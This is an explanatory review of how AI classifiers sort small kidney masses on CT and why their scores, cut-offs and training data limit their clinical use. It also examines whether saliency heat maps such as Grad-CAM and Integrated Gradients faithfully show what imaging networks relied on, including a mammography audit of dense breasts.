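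Oncocytoma is the most troublesome benign tumour. It makes up 4% to 7% of solid renal tumours and 30% of the benign masses that surgeons remove, according to the EAU. Angiomyolipoma is a benign growth of blood vessels, muscle and fat. Fat looks dark on CT, so a radiologist can usually recognize this tumour, but a fat-poor angiomyolipoma lacks this sign.

About 70% of kidney cancers are clear cell, 10% to 15% are papillary and 5% are chromophobe. For cancers that have not spread to distant organs, the EAU reports five-year survival of 81% for clear cell, 82% for papillary and 91% for chromophobe. Chromophobe cancer is often hard to tell from oncocytoma on a scan, and the World Health Organization's 2022 classification puts them in the same group. The classic form of papillary cancer brightens very little after contrast and can look like a cyst.

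### Surveillance, biopsy or surgery

A patient with a small mass can have it removed, have a needle biopsy first, or go on active surveillance, in which doctors repeat the scan at intervals and treat the mass if it changes. Ablation, which destroys the tumour with heat or cold, is less invasive than surgery but controls cancer less well. American and Canadian guidelines suggest a scan every three to six months in the first year and every six to 12 months after that, according to the guideline comparison *Management of Small Renal Masses*. The American Urological Association's triggers for treatment include a diameter above 3 cm and growth of more than 5 mm a year. The Canadian association's size threshold is 4 cm. Among patients under surveillance, 20% to 30% have treatment within about five years.

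Doctors disagree about who should be offered surveillance. The American guideline lists it as an option for otherwise healthy patients only if the mass is smaller than 2 cm, while the Canadian guideline allows it up to 4 cm and recommends it as the preferred option below 2 cm. Its use varies even more. Kronstedt and colleagues report that some urology practices in Michigan watched more than half of their patients with small masses, while others watched fewer than 5%.

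Biopsy can settle some of these cases. *Biopsy Provides Actionable Information Associated with Treatment Decisions* (2026) reviewed 1,395 patients who had a biopsy for a mass of 2 to 7 cm. Where the biopsy gave a diagnosis, 19.8% of patients had a benign or slow-growing tumour. Three-quarters of those, or about 15% of all patients with a diagnosis, went on surveillance, though some might have chosen it anyway. The EAU (2026) pocket guideline accepts surveillance as an alternative to surgery or ablation for patients whose biopsy shows oncocytoma. *Natural history of treated and untreated renal oncocytoma* (2022) pooled ten studies and found that no such patient under surveillance developed metastases or died of the tumour over a median of 35 months. Some urologists still doubt how accurate biopsy is for this tumour.

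It is hard to place a needle in a mass under 2 cm, and many patients never have a biopsy. A program that could extract the information a biopsy provides from the CT scan would be valuable, since the patient has already had the scan.

### Phases and outlines

The three standard CT scans are taken before the contrast dye is injected, in the early arterial phase, and in the nephrographic phase, when the dye fills the kidney tissue. Many classifiers also use a fourth scan from the excretory phase, when the dye drains into the urine-collecting system. Two tumours that look the same in one phase may brighten and fade at different rates.

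It isn't clear which phase matters most. In an experiment described in *Deep learning techniques for imaging diagnosis of renal cell carcinoma*, Tanaka and colleagues trained six networks on scans of 168 small tumours, each with a different phase or combination of phases. The network that used only the nephrographic phase did best, with 88% accuracy. But in a two-center study of 427 patients by Wu and colleagues, which Colarieti and colleagues review, the nephrographic phase did worst, with an AUC of 0.821, and the excretory phase did best, with 0.921. In both studies, the best single phase did better than all the phases combined. The datasets are small enough for chance to explain some of these differences.

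A person or a neural network must then outline the mass, so that the program measures the tumour and not the kidney around it. In *Machine learning based classification of aggressive and malignant renal tumors* (Aminy, Gala and colleagues, 2026), radiology trainees drew the outlines by hand and a radiologist with 20 years' experience checked them. Buali and colleagues describe a network by Lin and colleagues that was scored by Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap on which 1 means that the network's outline matches the human one exactly. The network scored 0.910 for tumours that were mostly outside the kidney's surface and 0.747 for tumours buried in the kidney, where the surrounding tissue has a similar brightness.

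A poor outline can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Zabihollahy and colleagues classified masses as benign or malignant with 83.75% accuracy when a person helped draw the outline and 77.36% when the program drew it alone. A radiologist can check the outline by eye, but not most of the steps that follow.

### The radiomics route

Radiomics turns the outlined mass into a list of measurements. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Renal Lesion Stratification in CT*, Häntze, de Boer and colleagues (2026) resampled each scan into 1 mm cubes so that scans with different slice thicknesses became comparable. They then limited the brightness values to a range suited to soft tissue and calculated 107 features for each mass. These features describe its shape, the spread of its brightness values, and its texture, meaning how those values are arranged.

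Take two rows of six pixels:

- 40, 40, 40, 80, 80, 80
- 40, 80, 40, 80, 40, 80

Two rows of pixels can have the same average brightness and the same spread even if neighbouring pixels differ once in one row and five times in the other. Brightness features can't separate these rows. Texture features count such patterns in three dimensions, and may pick up a fine mixture of living and dead tissue that a person reading the scan would see only as grey.

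A conventional classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which diagnosis. Häntze and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The features have names and fixed formulas, so researchers can list the ones that most influenced a result, although few radiologists would know how to use a texture value.

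A longer list of features is not necessarily better, because when there are many more features than patients, some features will match the diagnosis by luck. In one study that Colarieti and colleagues review, Gao and colleagues calculated 1,595 features for 113 patients. To reduce this problem, developers discard most of the features, as Maddalo and colleagues did when they cut 108 to 10. If developers use the test patients to choose which features to keep, the test score will be too high.

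### The network route

A network learns its own features from the images. Aminy and colleagues took one slice through the middle of the tumour in each of the four phases and stacked the slices, like the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph. Their network then learned, without using any diagnoses, to compress each patient's stack from 262,144 values to 512. During training, it received pairs of images and had to tell whether they were altered copies of the same image (rotated, rescaled or blurred) or came from different patients. This required it to keep whatever made each tumour distinctive.

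The researchers combined the 512 numbers with the tumour's diameter and clinical facts such as age and smoking history. They passed these to either a small network or a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. None of the 512 numbers has a name, so a radiologist can't check them. Other groups train a single network to go directly from the images to the diagnosis.

### The probability and the cut-off

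The classifier from Aminy and colleagues gives each mass three probabilities that add up to 1. If these are 0.30 for benign, 0.45 for slow-growing (indolent) cancer and 0.25 for aggressive cancer, the probability of malignancy is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the score of 0.70 into a label. The software would label this mass malignant with a cut-off of 0.50 but benign with a cut-off of 0.75. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also leads to surgery on more benign masses. A radiologist who sees only the label can't tell how close the score was to the cut-off. Even the score is useful only if about 70% of masses that score 0.70 turn out to be cancer. This property is called calibration, and the AUC does not measure it.

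### Malignancy, subtype and aggressiveness

Studies of "renal mass classification" may be predicting quite different things. The simplest task is to separate benign masses from malignant ones.

Subtype is a harder task because some types are rare. Häntze and colleagues trained on 2,854 lesions, of which only 112 were oncocytomas. Their best model had an AUC of 0.80 for oncocytoma in internal testing. That sounds respectable, but its average precision was 0.18. This measure is roughly the share of masses flagged as oncocytoma that really are, averaged over the possible cut-offs, so most of the flags would be false alarms. (Guessing would score about 0.04.)

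Results look better when a classifier has fewer tumour types to distinguish. Li and colleagues, whose study Colarieti and colleagues include, reached an external AUC of 0.988 for separating oncocytoma from chromophobe cancer, but a doctor would first have to know that the mass was one of those two. Uhlig and colleagues used a model to distinguish five tumour types, and its AUC was 0.81 in development and 0.75 on outside patients.

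Researchers need a rule for labeling a cancer aggressive or indolent from its pathology report, and these rules differ between studies. Tao and colleagues call a clear cell cancer aggressive if it has high-grade areas, dead tissue or certain abnormal cells, or has invaded major veins or the surrounding fat. Aminy and colleagues also count cancers larger than 4 cm that have passed the earliest stage. A low-grade 5 cm clear cell cancer that meets none of Tao and colleagues' criteria would therefore be indolent in their study but aggressive in Aminy and colleagues' study.

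The second rule has a large effect on the results. Aminy and colleagues tested several combinations of inputs in 448 patients:

| Inputs | AUC, aggressive or indolent | AUC, malignant or benign |
|---|---|---|
| CT images | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Nine clinical facts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Nine clinical facts and tumour size | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| All of these (best version for each task) | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The images added nothing to the prediction of aggressiveness once the model had the tumour's diameter. This is expected, because diameter is part of the definition of aggressiveness. The AUC of 0.90 therefore mostly reflects size, which any radiologist can measure with an on-screen ruler. For malignancy, most of the predictive power came from the images and size added little, but the AUC was much lower.

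### How the models compare with radiologists

The largest direct comparison with radiologists comes from Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence links CT images to pathologic features and survival outcomes*. They analyzed 13,261 CT volumes from 4,557 patients and trained one multiphase network to predict malignancy and another to predict aggressiveness. On a test set of prospectively enrolled patients, the AUC was 0.871 for malignancy and 0.783 for aggressiveness. The malignancy network did better than the average of seven experienced radiologists, though the best of them may have matched it.

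The malignancy result held up fairly well on scans from other sources. The conference abstract, *Artificial intelligence links pre-operative multi-phase CT images to pathologic features, survival outcomes*, gives AUCs of 0.856 on an external test set and 0.881 on public scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA). It also reports that, in the external set, patients whose tumours the network classified as aggressive died of the disease at about 21 times the rate of those with tumours classified as indolent. Some difference was inevitable, because the labels depend on how far pathologists found the cancer had progressed. But the network's score still predicted survival after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors.

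The radiologists were significantly more accurate with the model's help, according to AuntMinnie's *Deep learning plus CT imaging can assess incidental kidney masses*. They also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the model. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the radiologists and the model may complement each other. This is plausible, but a radiologist benefits from a model that makes different mistakes only if they can tell which one is wrong in a given case.

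An earlier study gives a better idea of how much depends on the radiologist. Dai and colleagues developed a network with CT scans from 1,703 patients and tested how well it picked out benign masses under 3 cm, as Hall (2024), in *CT Study*, reports. These are the results at outside hospitals:

| Reader | AUC | Benign masses recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.80 | 48% |
| Radiologists specializing in urology | 0.84 | 59% |
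| Other radiologists | 0.74 | 27% |
| Urologists | 0.66 | 26% |

The urologists and general radiologists had the most to gain from the network, but they are presumably also the least able to tell when it is wrong. At outside hospitals, it correctly identified only 26% of benign masses under 1 cm, compared with 58% for the specialists.

Tao and colleagues trained a model, RenalCLIP, on CT scans paired with their radiology reports. The full study covered 27,866 scans from 8,809 patients. The model's AUC for malignancy was 0.841, with a sensitivity of 82.7% and a specificity of 73.5%, when tested on 1,017 patients from five hospitals whose data were not used in training. The AUC fell to 0.762 for masses up to 4 cm, which Tao and colleagues call insufficient to guide decisions independently. The AUC for aggressiveness was 0.703 overall and 0.655 for the small masses.

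On the TCIA scans, RenalCLIP's AUC for malignancy was only 0.680. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of benign lesions, which made up 3.3% of the total. A low share of benign cases doesn't in itself lower an AUC, but it makes the estimate imprecise, because it rests on about 14 patients with benign lesions. The model may also have performed poorly on unfamiliar scanners or tumour types, but there are too few benign cases to tell.

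These three projects are less independent than they look. Xiong is also an author of the RenalCLIP paper, Dai works at the same Shanghai hospital, and the hospitals that supplied RenalCLIP's training data are all in China.

Results with MRI are similar. Xi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning to distinguish benign from malignant renal lesions*, combined MRI scans with clinical data in a dataset of 1,162 lesions. Their model was right 70% of the time and the experts averaged 60%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). About 56% of the lesions were malignant, so calling every lesion cancer would have been nearly as accurate as the experts. The model found 92% of the cancers, compared with 80% for the experts, but it labelled only 41% of the benign lesions correctly, so it would have spared few patients an operation.

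### Radiomics in 2026

Xiong and colleagues found that their networks beat radiomics, but Häntze and colleagues found the reverse. On 234 lesions from outside their training hospitals, their radiomics model classified subtype with an AUC of 0.88. A network trained from scratch reached 0.72, and three foundation models (large networks that other groups had already trained on many kinds of medical scan) reached between 0.69 and 0.77.

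The two studies differed in their tasks and in how they trained their networks. A foundation model built for whole-body anatomy may also lose fine texture, as Häntze and colleagues suggest. RenalCLIP's results fit that explanation, since this kidney-specific model outperformed general CT models.

The score of 0.88 comes from an outside test set that contained cysts and three types of cancer but no oncocytomas or angiomyolipomas, which are benign solid masses. Cysts made up 40% of the set and are often easy to recognize. The score therefore shows little about how well the classifier can tell whether a solid mass is benign, and mistakes in that decision lead to unnecessary surgery.

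Colarieti and colleagues reviewed 72 reports published since 2020 on CT radiomics for renal tumours and concluded that the method remains investigational. Most of the studies used existing records, and few tested their models on truly separate patients. The reviewers also scored the quality of 25 studies they had chosen as illustrations. The median score was 16 out of 36, which may not represent the field.

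### The patients who never had surgery

Because the labels come from pathology, nearly all of these models were trained on patients who had surgery. Aminy and colleagues included only people who had part or all of a kidney removed, and Dai and colleagues used only surgical patients, though Tao and colleagues also accepted biopsies. Surgeons operate on masses that already look worrying, so the data leave out masses that doctors judged safe to watch. A hospital might well use the software on those masses too.

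Patients who have surgery can be unrepresentative of patients with renal masses. Larger masses are generally more likely to be cancer, but in the operated group reported by Aminy and colleagues, the benign masses averaged 4.2 cm and the cancers about 4.0 cm. Pain was also more common with benign masses (27% of patients) than with cancers (15%). This is probably because many small, painless benign masses were never operated on, while large or painful ones were. A model trained on this group would learn that size is almost useless for predicting malignancy, which is wrong for patients in a surveillance clinic.

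The missing patients could bias the accuracy figures in either direction. If surgeons mostly remove benign masses that look like cancer, the test is unusually hard and the model may do better on ordinary benign masses. If the watched cancers are smaller and less distinctive than the operated ones, the model may miss more of them. Local policy also affects which patients appear in the surgical records. At a practice that watches fewer than 5% of its patients, the records include almost everyone. Roswell Park, a US cancer center, recommends surveillance to more than 95%, so its surgical records would include only the most worrying cases.

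Many people under surveillance for a renal mass have a cancer that is growing slowly or not at all. UroToday's *SUO 2025* (2025) describes a surveillance cohort in which doctors biopsied nearly half the patients. Of the biopsies that gave a diagnosis, 82% showed cancer, yet only one patient developed metastases. Doctors may have chosen the more suspicious masses for biopsy, so the share of cancers among all the masses under surveillance may be lower.

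Adding patients diagnosed by imaging alone, as Xi and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. Doctors can diagnose only the easy benign masses this way, such as angiomyolipomas with visible fat. To include the harder ones, researchers would need biopsies or years of follow-up from patients whom doctors had chosen to monitor.

### How prevalence changes a "benign" answer

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a new group of patients, its answers would become more or less reliable as the share of cancers changed. Suppose that a model labels 90% of cancers malignant and 60% of benign masses benign. For every 100 masses, it would give these results:

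| | 90 malignant | 80 malignant | 60 malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled benign | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Benign masses labelled benign | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| "Benign" answers that are right | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| "Malignant" answers that are right | 95% | 90% | 77% |

In general, if p is the share of masses that are malignant:

share of "benign" answers that are right = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

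When 80% of masses are malignant, as in a typical surgical series of small masses, two in five of those labelled "benign" are cancers. When 60% are malignant, the proportion falls to one in five, but the radiologist sees the same label on the screen. With the sensitivity and specificity RenalCLIP had in external testing, a "benign" label would be right only about half the time if 80% of masses were malignant.

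A hospital could make a "benign" result more reliable by lowering the cut-off for "malignant". If that raised sensitivity to 98% and lowered specificity to 30%, then in a group of 100 masses, 80 of them malignant, "benign" results would be right 79% of the time. But the model would identify only 6 of the 20 benign masses, and the patients with the other 14 would be no better off than without it.

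### What each mistake costs

The harm from a missed cancer depends on what happens after the software labels it benign. If the patient goes on surveillance, later scans will probably show the tumour growing while surgeons can still remove it. Kronstedt and colleagues put the risk of later spread at under 0.1% for masses under 2 cm, closer to 0.1% than to 1% for those under 3 cm, and about 2% to 3% for those between 3 and 4 cm. If the patient is told the mass is benign and has no more scans, its growth may go unnoticed until it causes symptoms. Five-year survival is 93% for kidney cancer confined to the kidney and 17% once it has reached distant organs.

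A needless operation carries a risk of death of about 0.4% to 0.8%, and survivors may have bleeding, infection, a urine leak or a permanent loss of kidney function. So for masses under 3 cm, the operation may be more likely to kill the patient than the tumour is to spread. These figures are averages, and a fit 45-year-old faces less danger from surgery and has more years in which a tumour could grow. Some of the review's authors also work at Roswell Park, so they may be more willing than most urologists to recommend surveillance.

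Rich, Bajakian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence workflow*, tried to weigh these harms by simulating 10,000 patients over ten years. The best CT workflow with AI cost $9,080 per patient, compared with $10,601 for standard care, and added 0.02 years of life in good health, or about eight days. This workflow left out the network's numerical summary of the images, though the version that included it did almost as well. The result depends on the models being as accurate in practice as the simulation assumed. Several of the researchers also worked on the Aminy study.

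A "benign" result is more likely to be right for a mass below 2 cm, but many doctors would watch a mass that small whatever the result. Above 4 cm, a correct "benign" result could spare someone a major operation, but more than 90% of masses are malignant and the result is least reliable. Dai and colleagues propose using a "benign" result as a reason for a specialist to look at the scan again and, if the specialist's reading clearly differs from the software's result, to choose surveillance or a biopsy. For a larger mass, biopsy seems safer because it can show whether the software was right before anyone decides to leave the tumour in place.

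## Heat maps: how they are made and whether they show what the model used

To show a radiologist what influenced a network's answer, developers usually lay a heat map over the image. Red or yellow marks the regions that most influenced the output, and blue marks those that influenced it least. A red patch over a tumour may be evidence that the network recognized the tumour, but the map also depends on the method used to calculate it. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, three widely used methods, can give different maps for the same image and network.

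### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the network's last convolutional layer, whose maps respond to complicated patterns but still preserve information about position. Here A₁, A₂ and so on are these maps, and y is the network's score for the category being explained, such as "malignant".

The program first calculates the gradient at every position of every map, meaning how much y would change if the value there rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the Z positions in each map, which gives one weight per map:

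αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Next it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for "malignant". At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which shows up as a warm colour. Where the values are 1 and 5, the total is −1.0, which is set to zero. Tissue at the second position lowered the score for cancer, but on the screen it looks the same as tissue that had no effect, so a radiologist can't tell from the heat map what counted against cancer.

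The map is also coarse. It had 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and on a mammogram one cell may cover about 6 mm. That is too large to show whether the network responded to the spiky edge of a mass or to a speck of calcium beside it.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that gives every pixel its own value. It compares the image with a baseline that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a completely black image. The program brightens the baseline in small steps until it becomes the real image. At each step it calculates the gradient of the network's output F for each pixel, and it then averages these gradients and multiplies by the pixel's total change in brightness:

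IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

The steps are needed because a gradient at the real image can be misleading. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the pixel's value is 2, the gradient there is zero, as though the pixel didn't matter. But between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the pixel's value of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

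The pixel values always add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. If a network outputs 0.82 for a mammogram and 0.02 for a black baseline image, the pixel values sum to 0.80.

Completeness guarantees the sum of the pixel scores, but not that the sum is divided sensibly among the pixels. A pixel as black as the baseline always scores zero, however much it affected the network's output, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Fatty tissue is dark on a mammogram, so this method gives it small scores even if large dark areas led the network to assign category A.

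Sundararajan and colleagues describe another case in which the division of credit is debatable. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input. Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, splits the credit equally. They concede that preferring either method is "somewhat subjective". Proofs show that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path from baseline to image in advance.

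### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus used a more direct method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again, recorded the change in its output and moved the square along:

importance of a region = score for the image − score with the region covered

When they covered a dog's face in a picture that also contained a ball, the network's answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

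Occlusion is easy to understand but slow. Moving a window in 6 mm steps over a breast that covers 159 square centimetres takes about 440 runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a breast contains two clusters of calcifications and either would be enough for a high score, covering one barely changes the score, so both may look unimportant. The result also depends on the size of the window and on what fills it, since a grey square on a mammogram could itself look like a mass.

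### Where, but not why

Even a perfect heat map shows only a location. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat, where Grad-CAM marks the animal but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a finer method, Guided Backpropagation, to bring out the stripes, but both Guided Backpropagation and the combination later did badly in tests of faithfulness.

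The radiologist already knows where a renal mass is, and someone may have outlined it for the program. If the heat map colors the mass red, the radiologist still can't tell whether the network responded to how the mass brightened after contrast, to dead tissue inside it or to its size. An oncocytoma and a chromophobe cancer in the same place could produce the same map.

### What a map can show about density

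Density poses a harder problem because the evidence is spread over the whole breast. In *Toward explainable AI approaches for breast imaging*, Cavalcante, Moreira and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign the four density categories and made Grad-CAM maps of its answers. The maps spread across the whole breast in the almost entirely fatty category and concentrated on areas with more fibrous and glandular tissue in the other three.

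The researchers judged these maps by eye and took them as confirmation that the network used clinically relevant regions. A density network would be unlikely to use anything else, and a radiologist can already see where the dense tissue is. The boundary between categories B and C depends on how much dense tissue there is and how compact it is, so a map centred on that tissue would probably look much the same for either category. The network chose the wrong category for about a quarter of the images, usually a neighbouring one, and the maps would be little help in finding those images.

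A density map can expose a gross error, such as a warm patch over a pacemaker. Cavalcante and colleagues show examples with implants, clips and compression paddles where the map stays on breast tissue, which is mildly reassuring about the network.

A more useful map might explain the difference between two scores. Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so a program could subtract the score for B from the score for C and mark the tissue that raised the difference. The map would still not tell the radiologist how close the breast was to the boundary between B and C.

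### Does the map land on the lesion?

Cancer detection has a specific target, so researchers can compare a heat map with a lesion that a radiologist has outlined. This comparison tests localization but not faithfulness, because a map that misses the lesion may still correctly show what the network used. In that case, the map is useful evidence that the network's answer has little to do with the tumour.

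The simplest localization test is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the hottest point on the map lies on the lesion. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of maps. A large lesion is easier to hit by chance, and the score depends on only one point in each map.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, also uses a measure called energy lift, which takes in the whole map and allows for the size of the lesion. It compares the saliency (the heat map's values) per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast. If the lesion covers a share m of the breast and receives a share E of the saliency, then, leaving out a small smoothing term:

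energy lift = log₂ { (E / m) / [(1 − E) / (1 − m)] }

If a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 5% of the saliency, its share of the saliency divided by its share of the area is 0.05 / 0.013, or about 3.85. The same calculation for the rest of the breast gives 0.95 / 0.987, or about 0.96. The ratio of the two results is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the map scores 2 bits. An evenly spread map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. The smoothing term matters only when the lesion receives almost no saliency, where the logarithm would otherwise approach minus infinity.

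In this example, 95% of the saliency lies outside the lesion, so a radiologist might see a map that is mostly in the wrong place, even though a score of 2 bits sounds good.

In early tests on chest X-rays, heat maps located abnormalities poorly. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on collapsed lungs, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.224. A single fixed mask, made by averaging the outlines from other patients, scored 0.142, which was as good as or better than most of the methods, although the mask contained no information about the patient being examined. A network trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.404, and Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network when the goal is to locate an abnormality.

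Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a later study that compared maps from seven methods with a human benchmark across ten conditions. In that study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Grad-CAM fell furthest short on small abnormalities with complex shapes. It localized better when the model was more confident, so it is unclear whether a map indicates errors any better than the confidence score does.

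### Does the map depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement for faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and remade the heat map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same as before can't be showing what the trained network learned. In a related test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

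When the researchers randomized the network's weights, Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the signs of the values were scrambled, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. Someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

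Arun and colleagues ran the same test on their chest X-ray networks. XRAI's maps landed on the abnormality more often than those of the other methods, but they changed too little to pass the test, so much of their appearance didn't depend on what the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing on one dataset doesn't rule out a method for others. Passing is also weak evidence that a map shows what the model used, because the map can change with the model's weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

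### Removing the marked pixels

A stronger test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and runs the network again. If those pixels mattered, the network's confidence should fall quickly. The deletion version removes pixels in steps, from most to least important, and measures the area under the confidence curve, so a smaller area indicates a better map. The insertion version starts with an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area indicates a better map.

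Filling the gaps with black squares makes an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Earlier researchers got around this by retraining the network on the altered images. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues introduced a test called ROAD, which fills each gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. ROAD ranked the heat-map methods in nearly the same order with and without retraining, so it can skip retraining, which takes a lot of computation.

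Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the filling matters. They trained a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how strongly each should influence the others, to classify breast MRI scans. They then ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Attention masking, the last of these, takes a patch out of the network's calculations without painting over it. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for three heat-map methods and for removal in random order:

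| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

(HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's own patch weights.)

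When tested with black patches, HiResCAM looks no better than chance, and the other two methods barely beat chance. All three are clearly better than chance when tested with attention masking. A developer could therefore make the same map look worthless or faithful by choosing the test.

In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, every method designed to explain a particular category marked the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores across the test set differed substantially. A radiologist comparing the pictures would have had no way to choose between the methods. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, which limits how far the ranking applies to better models. This low accuracy doesn't undermine the warning about the test, because a map should reflect what a network does even when the network is wrong.

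### Heat maps in dense breasts

Jaheen's audit used these tests together to check whether maps are worse for women with dense breasts. It covered 1,345 mammogram views of malignant lesions from 751 patients, with 632 views of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense breasts. Jaheen trained three types of network to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, and made each view's maps with a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. The networks did not grade density, so the audit provides no evidence about the maps that density software might produce.

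The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of dense-breast views and 58% of other views. A random point would have hit slightly more often in the dense breasts, so chance hits don't explain the difference.

Much of the gap came from the type of lesion. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than masses on energy lift. Jaheen adjusted for this and for other differences, such as the size of the lesion and breast. These are the gaps between dense and non-dense breasts, with negative numbers meaning worse maps in dense breasts:

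| Method | Energy lift, unadjusted (bits) | Energy lift, adjusted (bits) | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's adjusted gap in energy lift was statistically significant, and most of it came from one of the three network types. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, which fitted the data better, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant. Occlusion's gap shrank, Grad-CAM's barely changed, and Integrated Gradients' gap went from slightly positive to negative.

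The adjusted figures may not be the right ones, because dense tissue may hide masses more than it hides calcifications. If so, density itself changes which cancers doctors find, and adjusting for lesion type would remove part of its effect. When adjusted only for breast size, the view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. For a radiologist reading a dense mammogram, the unadjusted result matters most. Whatever the reason, the hottest point on the map was outside the cancer in 56% of these views.

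Jaheen then looked for the cause. A simple filter that marks spots standing out from their surroundings, without using a network, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous. The gap was larger for all three heat-map methods, but after correction only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the filter's. The heat maps' gap disappeared when Jaheen randomized the networks' weights, which suggests that it depends on what the networks had learned.

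Another test filled in the lesion using the surrounding tissue and compared the resulting fall in the malignancy score with the fall after filling in similar regions elsewhere. In dense breasts, the networks relied less on the lesion, both before and after adjustment, and were less accurate, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the network was using other tissue. The ROAD test is consistent with this, because removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones in 94% to 99% of views.

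The images were digitized films from a single collection, so the figures may not hold for modern digital mammograms. The audit included only views in which a radiologist had found the lesion, so it missed cancers completely hidden by dense tissue. Radiologists would most want help with those cancers, but a heat map is unlikely to mark them if the network can't detect them.

### Heat maps for kidney CT

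Two 2026 papers present Grad-CAM maps as explanations for networks that sort kidney CT images into normal, cyst, stone and tumour. Neither network separates benign tumours from malignant ones, so even a map that accurately showed what the network used would not help a patient decide about surgery.

Both papers use a public collection of about 12,400 images, many of which are slices from the same patient's scan. If slices from one patient are in both the training and test sets, a network can do well on the test by recognizing that patient's anatomy.

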